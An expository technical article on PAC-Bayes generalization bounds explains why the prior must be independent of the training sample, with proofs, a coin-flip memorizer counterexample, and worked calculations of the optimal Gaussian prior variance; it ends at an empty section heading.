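# Choosing the prior in PAC-Bayes bounds when the best prior depends on the sample

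## What a PAC-Bayes bound says

A PAC-Bayes bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on a randomized predictor's error on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's error on its training sample and on how far the predictor's distribution lies from a reference distribution fixed beforehand. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the inequality holds with high probability over the draw of the sample. Alquier (2024) recounts in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* that David McAllester proved the first such bounds in 1998 and 1999, John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter form in 2001, and Andreas Maurer sharpened it in 2004. Olivier Catoni developed a parallel family of bounds from 2003 onwards.

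### Training error and true error

The training sample S for an image classifier consists of n pairs, each an image and its correct label, drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution ("i.i.d."). A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1. In classification, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true error R(h) of a predictor h is its average loss on a new pair from the distribution, and its training error R̂(h) is its average loss on the n pairs in S. We can compute R̂(h) from the sample, but not R(h), because we don't know the distribution.

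For a single predictor h chosen before seeing S, R̂(h) and R(h) are close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1−δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. But training violates the condition because it uses S to pick h, and a search through many predictors tends to find one whose training error is low partly by luck.

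The simplest remedy is the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 0.3 on Saturday and 0.2 on Sunday, the chance of rain over the weekend is at most 0.5, however the weather on the two days is related. (If the days are independent, it is 0.44.) If the search runs over M predictors and each one's inequality fails with probability at most δ/M, then all M inequalities hold together with probability at least 1−δ, so the inequality holds for whichever predictor the search selects. The margin grows to √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). In Alquier's example, the best of 100 classifiers has an error of 0.26 on 1,000 examples. The margin is 6.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for one classifier fixed in advance, so the bound on the true error is 0.322.

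### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

A network with k real-valued weights represents infinitely many predictors, so ln M is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by working with probability distributions over predictors (van Erven, 2014, *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial: A Continuous Union Bound*). A randomized predictor with distribution Q draws fresh weights from Q each time it labels an input. Its true error R(Q) and training error R̂(Q) are the averages of R(h) and R̂(h) over those draws.

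A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions over predictors. The **prior** P is a reference distribution that must be independent of the sample used to compute the training error. The **posterior** Q is any distribution the learner chooses after seeing that sample. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorem does not require P and Q to have their Bayesian meanings. Van Erven remarks that the prior need not have anything to do with prior beliefs, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that Bayes' rule need not connect the prior and posterior. For a neural network, Q is often a Gaussian centered on the trained weights.

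The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. It is the average under Q of ln(dQ/dP), the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. For finitely many predictors, it is the sum of Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over every predictor h. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of predictors that has zero probability under P. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

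Suppose P is uniform over eight predictors. A posterior that puts all its weight on one of them has a KL divergence of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, the same ln M as in the union bound. A posterior that splits its weight evenly between two of them has a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The divergence is smaller when the posterior is more spread out, so a network can get a good bound if many weight settings near the trained one work about equally well.

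### The two standard forms

For any prior P independent of S and any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of S, for all posteriors Q at once:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

This is essentially McAllester's bound with better constants. The tighter form compares the two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins. Write kl(q‖p), in small letters, for the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability p:

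kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

Then, under the same conditions,

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) proves this for n ≥ 8 and any loss between 0 and 1. The square-root form follows directly from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)².

The coin form does not isolate R(Q), so finding the bound on R(Q) takes a short numerical calculation. The bound is the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q)‖p) is at most c, where c is the right-hand side. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) points out that kl(q‖p) rises strictly as p increases from q, so there is only one crossing point and any root-finder will do. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, start from the square-root bound, R̂(Q) + √(c/2), and take five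 steps of Newton's method. Because kl is convex in p and the starting point is at or above the crossing, each step moves down towards the crossing without overshooting, so stopping early still gives a valid bound.

Both forms concern the randomized predictor and give no guarantee for the single network at the centre of Q. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, object that some uses cannot tolerate random answers, such as medical diagnosis, where a patient's result should not be redrawn at each visit. A partial solution is to have the predictors vote, weighted by Q. The vote is wrong on an example only if predictors holding at least half the weight are wrong on it, so its true error is at most 2R(Q).

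### What a nat costs in percentage points

The numerator of the penalty has two parts. KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and Maurer interprets it as the information gained in specializing from P to Q, which normally comes from the sample. The other part, ln(2√n/δ), is small. It combines ln(1/δ), which accounts for the confidence level, with ln(2√n), which comes from the proof. Earlier versions had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n), and Maurer's small change to this term greatly improves the confidence. At n = 10,000, a bound that previously had a failure probability of 1 in 100 now has one below 1 in 10,000. The sum of the two parts is then divided by n or 2n.

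For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√n/δ) is 8.3 nats. With a training error of 5%, the bounds are as follows.

| KL(Q‖P), in nats | Penalty, square-root form | Bound on R(Q), square-root form | Bound on R(Q), coin form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 7.4 points | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 22.5 points | 27.5% | 20.7% |
| 20,000 | 100.0 points | 105.0% | 90.1% |

The first hundred nats add 5.4 points to the square-root penalty, but at 1,000 nats, one more nat adds about 0.01 points. In the third row, Newton's method goes from 27.5% to 21.2% in one step and reaches 20.7% in the next.

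The coin form improves most on the square-root form when the training error is close to zero, as it usually is for neural networks. If R̂(Q) = 0, the inversion has an exact solution, R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−c). With 100 nats, this bound is 1.1%, compared with 7.4% for the square-root form. The penalty then shrinks roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The last row of the table shows a **vacuous bound**: a bound on an error rate that is 1 or more and so says nothing. The square-root form becomes vacuous at the latest when the numerator reaches 2n nats. The coin form stays below 100% there, but a ceiling of 90% is hardly more use. Alquier gives a network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1, as an example. Under a uniform prior, singling out one such network costs 1,000,100 × ln 2, about 693,000 nats, and with 10,000 training images the penalty comes to about 5.9, or 590 percentage points. (Alquier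 prints 13.58, apparently a slip of arithmetic. The bound is vacuous either way.)

For years, generalization bounds for deep networks were mostly vacuous. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that bounds covering every possible weight vector at once still are. Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that a PAC-Bayes bound can be non-vacuous. They trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 images, then adjusted a Gaussian Q around the trained weights to make the bound small. For a network with about 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats and the randomized network's training error was 0.028. Inverting the coin form gave a bound of 0.161; the square-root form would have given about 0.24. The randomized network's error on test images was 0.034, so the bound was loose by a factor of almost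 five, but it established that the network had learned something. They also trained a network of the same shape on random labels. Its KL divergence was 201,131 nats and the square-root penalty alone was 1.352, so the bound was vacuous, as it should be when no predictor can beat guessing.

R̂(Q) is an average over infinitely many weight settings, so no one can compute it exactly for a network. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from Q, averaged their training errors, and added a small margin for sampling error. That margin could fail with probability 0.01, and the PAC-Bayes bound with probability 0.025. By the union bound, the chance that either fails is at most 0.035, so the final figure holds with probability at least 0.965. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) uses the same two steps, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still states the bound in that form, with one coin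 inversion inside another.

### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

Most applications to neural networks take both distributions to be Gaussian, because the KL divergence then has a closed formula. In the simplest case both are isotropic, meaning that every weight has the same variance and the weights vary independently. Let P have mean μ_P and variance σ_P² per weight, and let Q have mean μ_Q and variance σ_Q². In k dimensions,

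KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ (kσ_Q² + ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖²)/σ_P² − k + k ln(σ_P²/σ_Q²) ]

where ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² is the squared distance between the two means. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) splits the expression into a mean component and a variance component, which in this case are

‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / (2σ_P²)  and  (k/2) [ σ_Q²/σ_P² − 1 − ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²) ]

The mean component depends on how far training has moved the weights from the centre of the prior, in units of the prior's width. The variance component is zero when the two variances are equal. Otherwise every weight contributes the same amount, and the factor k can make the total large even when the mismatch is small. If the prior variance is twice the posterior variance, each weight contributes 0.097 nats. For 100,000 weights this adds up to about 9,700 nats, which with n = 10,000 gives a penalty of 70 percentage points even if the means have not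 moved.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, attributes the vacuous bounds of deep networks to this component. Successive layers amplify any noise in the weights, so Q has to be very narrow to keep its training error low, and when Q is narrow and P is wide, every weight adds to the KL divergence. This effect is real but less inevitable than Vashishtha suggests. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the divergence was only about 0.011 nats per weight. They gave each weight its own posterior variance, which probably explains much of why the divergence was so small, because a weight with little effect on the output can stay nearly as spread out as the prior and add almost nothing.

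The learner chooses μ_Q and σ_Q² in these formulas. The bound holds for all Q at once, so the learner can train the network first and then pick the Q that gives the smallest bound. The prior's mean and variance matter just as much to the result, but P has to be specified before the trained weights are known. *Fisher SAM* (2022), a paper on a training method that seeks out flat regions of the loss, observes that the prior with the smallest KL divergence is Q itself. Choosing that prior would put every network, however trained, in the first row of the table above. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) notes that the best prior variance also depends on the trained weights.

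## Why the prior may not depend on the training sample

The formula for the bound allows setting P = Q after training, but one of the three steps in its proof requires P to be independent of S.

### The proof of the bound

Take a single predictor h, chosen without looking at S, and define

W(h, S) = exp( n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) )

W equals 1 when the training error on S matches the true error, and it grows exponentially as the difference between them increases. The average of W(h, S) over all samples of size n, written E_S[W(h, S)], is the exponential moment. Maurer proved that it is at most 2√n.

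For a loss of 0 or 1, a short calculation shows why the moment is so small. If h has true error p, the probability of exactly j errors on n examples is C(n, j) p^j (1−p)^(n−j), where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose which examples are wrong. When there are j errors, W equals (j/n)^j (1−j/n)^(n−j) divided by p^j (1−p)^(n−j). Multiplying the two cancels p, and the moment becomes

E_S[W(h, S)] = Σ C(n, j) (j/n)^j (1−j/n)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, n

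Each term is the probability of j heads in n tosses of a coin with bias j/n, so it is at most 1, and the sum is at most n + 1. Maurer tightens this bound to 2√n using Stirling's formula for factorials, and a convexity argument extends the result to losses between 0 and 1. At n = 10,000, the sum is about 126 and 2√n is 200. Maurer's proof assumes n ≥ 8, but Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, point out that a numerical check confirms the bound for smaller n.

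The proof now has to get from one fixed predictor to a posterior Q that depends on S. It begins with a change of measure, which trades an average under Q for an average under P. For any function F of the predictor,

E_Q[F] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^F]

To see this, we can move the divergence to the left-hand side. The difference E_Q[F] − KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(e^F · dP/dQ). By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the logarithm of the average under Q of e^F · dP/dQ, and that average is at most the average under P of e^F. The argument uses no probability over samples, so the inequality holds for each sample separately, for any P and Q.

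Now put F(h) = n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), so that e^F is W. Because kl is convex, its value at the averaged error rates is at most its average value, which gives

n · kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z_P(S), where Z_P(S) = E_{h∼P}[W(h, S)]

Q does not appear in Z_P(S), so whatever posterior the learner picks, the only remaining unknown is this number, which depends on the prior and the sample.

The next step finds the average of that number over samples by exchanging two averages:

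E_S[Z_P(S)] = E_S E_{h∼P}[W(h, S)] = E_{h∼P} E_S[W(h, S)] ≤ 2√n

Tonelli's theorem permits exchanging the averages over S and h for any nonnegative quantity, provided that P does not depend on S. The inner average is then over S with h fixed, so Maurer's inequality applies to it.

The proof finishes with Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So Z_P(S) ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1−δ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the coin form of the bound. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, 2√n/δ is 4,000, and the bound adds its logarithm, 8.3 nats, to every KL divergence. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest of the three steps.

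### Where a data-dependent prior breaks it

If the prior is a function of the sample, P_S, the change of measure and Markov's inequality still hold. The change of measure applies to each sample separately. But the proof can no longer exchange the average over the prior with the average over samples, because the prior varies with the sample.

For example, suppose there are two predictors and two equally likely samples, A and B. Let W be 9 for predictor 1 on sample A and for predictor 2 on sample B, and 1 in the other two cases. For each predictor, W averages 5 over the samples, so its average under any fixed prior is also 5. A prior chosen after seeing the sample can put all its weight on predictor 1 for A and on predictor 2 for B, which raises the average to 9.

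Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, state what remains true in general. For any rule that assigns a prior P_S and a posterior Q_S to each sample, with probability at least 1−δ,

n · kl(R̂(Q_S)‖R(Q_S)) ≤ KL(Q_S‖P_S) + ln(ξ/δ), where ξ = E_S E_{h∼P_S}[W(h, S)]

Earlier proofs used the fixed prior, the bounded loss and the i.i.d. data only to control ξ. A bound is therefore still possible with a data-dependent prior, but ξ is no longer guaranteed to be at most 2√n, so the proof needs another limit on ξ. Several later bounds provide one for priors that depend only weakly on each example.

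### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem makes this statement, which is true:

For every P: with probability at least 1−δ over S, the bound holds for all Q.

It is easy to misread as this one, which is false:

With probability at least 1−δ over S, the bound holds for all P and all Q.

A sample S is bad for a prior P if Z_P(S) exceeds 2√n/δ. The bad samples have total probability at most δ. This definition doesn't involve the posterior Q, so the bound holds for every posterior at once on all the other samples. Different priors have different sets of bad samples, and although each set has probability at most δ, together they can include every sample.

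A lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner has the same structure. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999, but one of them always wins. Someone who chooses a ticket after seeing the result can win every time, so the 0.999 applies only to a ticket chosen without knowledge of the result.

Maurer's proof also shows the asymmetry between P and Q. It establishes the inequality for an arbitrary rule that maps each sample to a posterior. The inequality therefore holds for the rule that maps each sample to its worst posterior, which is enough to cover all Q. The same argument can't cover all P, because mapping each sample to its worst prior would make P depend on S and invalidate the exchange. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that a bound can still cover several priors at once if the set of priors is fixed in advance and the bound includes an extra penalty.

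The same rule applies to every other quantity that the theorem treats as fixed. Catoni's bounds, for example, contain a free parameter whose best value depends on the sample. Foong and colleagues call it illegal to tune this parameter on S without a union bound. Doing so has only a small effect, since it gives exactly the coin form without its ln(2√n) term, which is 5.3 nats at n = 10,000. The resulting bound may even be true, and they treat it as a conjecture. Making the same mistake with the prior can put the bound too low by nearly 1, the full range of an error rate.

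### A predictor that memorizes coin flips

If each input is a random number between 0 and 1 and each label is a fair coin flip independent of the input, then every predictor has a true error of exactly 50%.

Suppose a learner stores n = 10,000 training pairs in a table. The trained predictor returns the stored label if an input is in the table and 0 otherwise. The inputs are continuous and never repeat, so the training error is zero and a new input is never in the table. Let the posterior Q put all its probability on this predictor, and set the prior P = Q after training.

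Then KL(Q‖P) = 0. With δ = 0.05, the square-root form bounds the true error by 2.0% and the coin form bounds it by 0.08%, but the true error is 50%. Both bounds fail like this on every sample, even though each should hold with probability at least 95%.

The proof fails at the exponential moment. The predictor that carries all the prior's weight has training error 0 and true error ½. Since kl(0‖½) = ln 2, this predictor has W = e^(n ln 2) = 2^n, and ξ is also 2^n. For n = 10,000, ξ has 3,011 digits, but the proof requires it to be at most 200.

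A predictor chosen in advance could also get all 10,000 coin flips right, and W would again be 2^n. But that happens with probability 2^(−n), so it adds exactly 1 to the average, which is the j = 0 term of the sum above. The proof still works with enormous values of W because they are correspondingly rare. Choosing the predictor after seeing the labels raises the probability that W = 2^n from 2^(−n) to 1.

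Setting P = Q is legitimate if the predictor was chosen without S. S then serves as a test set, and the standard Chernoff test-set bound gives kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. Foong and colleagues observe that the PAC-Bayes bound with Q = P is the same apart from an extra ln(2√n)/n. A KL divergence of zero is therefore appropriate for a predictor chosen independently of S. Setting P = Q after training is wrong because it treats the training set as a test set.

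A prior fixed in advance can give positive probability to only countably many predictors. The memorizer in this example is almost never one of them, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Suppose instead that the prior may use the 10,000 inputs but not their labels. This is harmless here only because the labels are independent of the inputs, so the average of W is the same once the inputs are known. If P is uniform over the 2^n ways of labeling the inputs, the divergence is n ln 2, or 6,931 nats, which is one bit for each memorized label. The coin form then gives a bound of 50.04%, just above the true error of 50%.

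### What "fixed" means

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out that the prior P only has to be statistically independent of the sample S used to compute the training error, although the phrase "a prior fixed in advance" suggests that P must be chosen before S is drawn. One can check for independence by imagining a single predictor drawn at random from P and asking whether S would be a fair test set for it. If it would, the average of W is at most 2√n and the proof holds.

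A prior that uses no information at all is usually poor. Rivasplata and colleagues describe it as "a wild guess" about where the posterior will end up. A prior can be a much better guess and still be independent of the training sample.

Training a network usually starts from random weights w₀, and P may be centred on them. Dziugaite and Roy did this in their 2017 experiment, and Alquier notes that they considered a prior centred on zero unsuitable. This choice is valid because, for each value of w₀, the prior is fixed and S has its usual distribution. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ for each w₀, and so at most δ overall. Since the trained weights also depend on w₀, centring P there brings it closer to Q without using S. But if someone trains from fifty initializations and keeps the one with the smallest bound, w₀ depends on S and the argument for the δ guarantee no longer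 applies.

The prior may come from an older data set or from a network that someone else trained, as long as that data set or the network's training data are independent of S. It may also come from part of the sample, if the bound uses only the remaining examples for the training error and n.

The prior may even depend on the unknown distribution that generates the examples, as *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out. Alquier gives the example of Catoni's localized prior, which multiplies the weight of each predictor h by e^(−βR(h)) for some β > 0 and so favours predictors with low true error. Another is the average of the posterior over all possible samples. Both priors are allowed because neither depends on the training sample, but nobody can compute them exactly without knowing the distribution, so they are used mainly in theoretical arguments.

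The prior must not depend on S, but it doesn't matter when it is written down. A colleague who has never had access to S, or to anything computed from it, can choose a valid prior after training has finished. But if a network was trained last year on images from the web, and some of those images are in S, a prior centred on that network is invalid because it depends on S. A prior variance chosen because it worked well in earlier runs on the same training set is invalid for the same reason.

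When a system learns from several data sets, a PAC-Bayes bound must specify which data the prior may not depend on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of tuning a language model. People compare the model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The paper bounds the gap between the tuned model's performance in deployment and its performance measured on n prompts, with several sampled responses, or rollouts, to each. The theorem requires a prior over the language model's parameters that is independent of these prompts and rollouts, and it then holds for all posteriors simultaneously. It sets no such condition for the preference data used to train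 the reward model.

Tang and colleagues apply the same standard to model selection. The developer must produce and specify the M saved versions of the model without using the evaluation sample. If the versions have equal prior weight, picking one by its evaluation results adds ln M nats to the KL term, or 3.0 nats for 20 versions.

The same problem arises for a parameter outside the prior. RLHF usually penalizes the language model for drifting away from a reference model, and developers cap extreme values of this penalty at some threshold. A lower threshold reduces the sampling error in the bound but distorts the penalty, so the best value balances the two effects. Tang and colleagues give a rule for estimating that value from the evaluation responses. Because their theorem treats the threshold as fixed, they describe the rule as a practical heuristic unless a further argument, such as splitting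 the sample, supports it. A prior variance taken from the trained weights is also only a heuristic without such an argument.

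## The best prior for a given posterior

How much a better prior could improve the bound depends on what is meant by "the best prior", which has three meanings in the literature. If any distribution is allowed, the best prior for a posterior Q is Q itself, which makes the KL divergence zero. This choice made the coin-flip memorizer look almost perfect. If the same prior must be used for every sample the learner might draw, the best one on average is the mean of the resulting posteriors. If the prior must come from a particular family, such as Gaussians with a given centre, the best prior for Q is the member P that minimizes KL(Q‖P).

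### The expected posterior

Suppose the learner has settled on a training procedure, which turns each sample S into a posterior Q_S. The expected posterior is the average of these distributions over all samples, Q̄ = E_S[Q_S]. For any prior P that is independent of S,

E_S[KL(Q_S‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q_S‖Q̄)] + KL(Q̄‖P)

We can prove this by writing ln(dQ_S/dP) as ln(dQ_S/dQ̄) + ln(dQ̄/dP) and averaging each part under Q_S and then over S. The first part gives the first term on the right. The function ln(dQ̄/dP) does not involve S, so averaging it under Q_S and then over S is the same as averaging it under Q̄, which gives KL(Q̄‖P). Only this term depends on P. It is never negative and is zero when P = Q̄, so the expected posterior gives the smallest average KL divergence of any fixed prior.

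The remaining term is the mutual information between the sample and a predictor drawn from its posterior, and no fixed prior can bring the average divergence below it. For example, when the memorizer's prior could use the inputs but not the labels, the expected posterior was the uniform distribution over the 2^n labelings. The divergence of 6,931 nats from that uniform prior was therefore already the minimum.

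*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* calls Q̄ the oracle prior and credits John Langford and Avrim Blum (2003) with first choosing a prior to minimize the expected value of the bound. Van Erven reports that McAllester called Q̄ "Langford's prior" at a 2013 workshop, because Langford had apparently noticed its optimality about thirteen years earlier, but he had no reference for this. The identity above appears in Catoni's *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning* (2006).

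Strictly, Q̄ minimizes the expected bound only when the bound is linear in the KL divergence. One such bound, which McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, derives from Catoni's results, holds with probability at least 1−δ for any λ > ½ fixed in advance:

R(Q) ≤ (R̂(Q) + (λ/n)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))) / (1 − 1/(2λ))

For the square-root form, Q̄ minimizes only an upper bound on the average penalty, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

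McAllester also puts Q̄ into a bound on the true error averaged over samples. The penalty is λ/n times E_S[KL(Q_S‖Q̄)], which measures how much the output of training varies from one sample to another. He takes this as a possible argument for bagging, which reduces that variation by averaging predictors trained on resampled data. The bound is tighter than the ordinary one, but he finds it harder to interpret. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) also optimizes a PAC-Bayes bound over the prior to get a bound in terms of mutual information. The best prior also has a closed form when a bound uses the Rényi divergence, which generalizes the KL divergence with a parameter α. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) shows that this prior is proportional to (E_S[Q_S(h)^α])^(1/α), which becomes the expected posterior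 as α approaches 1.

All these priors are valid, but computing them exactly requires knowing the data distribution. One could train again on a second, independent sample and use the new weights as an unbiased estimate of the mean of Q̄. But *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* points out that anyone who wants a tight guarantee should use most of the extra data to train a better classifier and keep a little to test it. The paper uses extra samples only to study why training generalizes.

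Catoni's localized priors are a stand-in for the expected posterior. Starting from a broad prior P₀, the posterior that minimizes Catoni's bound is the Gibbs posterior, proportional to P₀(h)e^(−λR̂(h)). Catoni guesses that its average over samples resembles P₀(h)e^(−βR(h)). He expects β to be smaller than λ, because an average of several distributions is usually less concentrated than each of them. This prior still contains the unknown R, but Catoni bounds the divergence from it using a similar distribution with R̂ in place of R. If the posterior is the Gibbs posterior with parameter β, the divergence disappears, and for β < n/2

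E_S[R(Q_S)] ≤ E_S[R̂(Q_S)] / (1 − 2β/n)

In exchange, the factor multiplying the training error increases. With n = 10,000 and β = 500, it is 1.11, compared with 1.03 in the ordinary bound, which keeps its KL term. Catoni concludes that localized bounds are better only in favourable circumstances, presumably when the sample is large relative to the model's complexity.

The Gibbs posterior minimizes the bound for a given prior, and using the expected posterior as the prior minimizes it for a given posterior rule. Van Erven asks whether alternating between these two steps leads to a stable prior, and whether there is only one. There are many trivial ones, since any prior P that puts all its weight on a single predictor is stable. The Gibbs posterior then equals P on every sample, so the average over samples does too. The KL divergence is zero, but the learner has learned nothing from the sample.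 A small divergence is therefore useful only if the training error is also small.

The expected posterior is the best prior only among priors that don't depend on any of the sample. A prior built from part of the sample can do better.

### The best variance for a Gaussian prior

A practical prior usually comes from a simple family. Take the isotropic Gaussians centred on a fixed point μ_P, such as the initial weights of the network, so that only the prior variance σ_P² is free. Write D² for the squared distance ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖². From the formula for two isotropic Gaussians,

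KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ (kσ_Q² + D²)/σ_P² − k + k ln(σ_P²/σ_Q²) ]

The first term falls as σ_P² grows, because a wide prior gives more weight to distant predictors. The logarithm rises, because a wide prior also spreads its weight more thinly. The derivative with respect to σ_P² is

½ [ k/σ_P² − (kσ_Q² + D²)/σ_P⁴ ]

It is negative for small σ_P², positive for large σ_P², and zero at just one point, which is therefore the minimum:

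σ*² = σ_Q² + ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖²/k

At this variance the first term in the brackets equals k and cancels the −k. Only the logarithm is left, and the divergence is

KL(Q‖P*) = (k/2) ln(1 + ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖²/(kσ_Q²))

where P* is the prior with variance σ*². A set of weights drawn from Q lies at an average squared distance of kσ_Q² + D² from μ_P. So σ*² is simply that distance per weight, and the best prior is as wide as it needs to be to reach the posterior from where it stands. (If μ_P were free as well, the best choice would be μ_P = μ_Q and σ_P² = σ_Q², and we would be back at P = Q.)

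The learner knows two of the quantities in σ*², μ_P and k, before training. But μ_Q is the vector of trained weights, which depend on S, and the learner normally picks σ_Q² after training too, so the best variance depends on the sample. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) considers an optimization algorithm whose parameters come from training, and there too the prior variance must be fixed before training. The prior and posterior use the same Gaussian noise, so the KL divergence reduces to a measure of how far the parameters drift over the algorithm's iterations.

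### A running example

Consider a small network with k = 1,000 weights, trained on n = 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.05. The prior has its centre at the initial weights. Training moves the weights by a squared distance of ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² = 40, or about 0.2 per weight, and the learner chooses a posterior variance of σ_Q² = 0.01. The best prior variance is then

σ*² = 0.01 + 40/1,000 = 0.05

and the divergence is 500 × ln 5, or about 805 nats. The gap term, meaning the square-root penalty that limits how far the true error can exceed the training error, is √((805 + 8.3)/20,000) = 0.202.

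This bound is not valid, because the prior variance of 0.05 came from the trained weights. Setting the variance to 1 before seeing the data would give a valid bound, but the divergence would be ½(50 − 1,000 + 1,000 ln 100), or about 1,828 nats, and the gap term would be 0.303. The difference between the two gap terms, 10 percentage points, is the most that a better variance could gain with the same posterior and centre, and a grid of priors recovers nearly all of it.

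A prior variance of 0.05 gives a valid bound if it is chosen before training, but the learner has no way of knowing then that 0.05 is the best value. Suppose that, over repeated samples, the trained weights scatter around μ_P like a Gaussian with variance 0.04 per weight. Adding the posterior's own variance of 0.01 gives an expected posterior that is exactly the Gaussian with centre μ_P and variance 0.05. Someone who knew the variance of 0.04 in advance could use this prior, and the divergence would average 805 nats. The best variance barely changes from sample to sample here, since the squared distance of 40 has a standard deviation of only 1.8.

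### What a wrong variance costs

To find the cost of any other prior variance, let Δ = ln(σ_P²/σ*²), so that Δ is positive for a prior that is too wide and negative for one that is too narrow. Since kσ_Q² + D² = kσ*², the first term of the KL formula becomes ke^(−Δ), and the logarithm splits into Δ + ln(σ*²/σ_Q²). Subtracting the divergence at the optimum leaves the excess

(k/2)(e^(−Δ) − 1 + Δ)

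The excess depends on how far the weights moved and how narrow the posterior is only through σ*². It is the same if the posterior has a different variance for each weight, provided that σ_Q² in the formula for σ*² is the average of these variances. In the running example, a few choices of prior variance give the following.

| Prior variance σ_P² | Δ | KL(Q‖P), in nats | Excess, in nats | Gap term |
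|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | −3.00 | 8,807 | 8,002 | 0.664 |
| 0.01 | −1.61 | 2,000 | 1,195 | 0.317 |
| 0.025 | −0.69 | 958 | 153 | 0.220 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 805 | 0 | 0.202 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 901 | 97 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1,828 | 1,023 | 0.303 |

A learner who has to guess the prior's width should guess high, because the excess grows exponentially in Δ when the prior is too narrow but only linearly when it is too wide. A prior 20 times too narrow adds 8,002 nats, compared with 1,023 for one 20 times too wide.

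In the row for 0.01, the prior variance equals the posterior variance. This removes the variance component of the divergence but raises the mean component to D²/(2σ_Q²) = 2,000 nats. At the optimum, the two components are about 400 and 405 nats. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, criticizes this choice as suboptimal in an earlier bound by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

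Near the optimum, the excess is about kΔ²/4, so small errors add little when k is modest. To keep the excess below one nat, |Δ| must be less than about 2/√k. This means choosing a variance within about 6% of the best one for 1,000 weights, and within 0.2% for a million. All the weights share one prior variance, so the same error applies to every weight. Doubling the best variance adds 97 nats for 1,000 weights and about 97,000 for a million. With n = 10,000, an excess of 97,000 nats makes the square-root bound vacuous whatever the rest of the divergence is.

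In a large network with a good bound, the wrong prior variance can add many times the divergence that the best one would give. If the prior variance in Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiment was close to the best one, doubling it without changing the posterior would have added some 45,000 nats to a divergence of 5,144 and raised the square-root penalty from about 0.22 to 0.68. Guessing the best variance to within a factor of two would take luck. "On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds" (2020) searched prior variances from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², a range of more than 300,000 to 1, for its experiments on two sets of small images.

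### An experiment with a deliberately invalid prior

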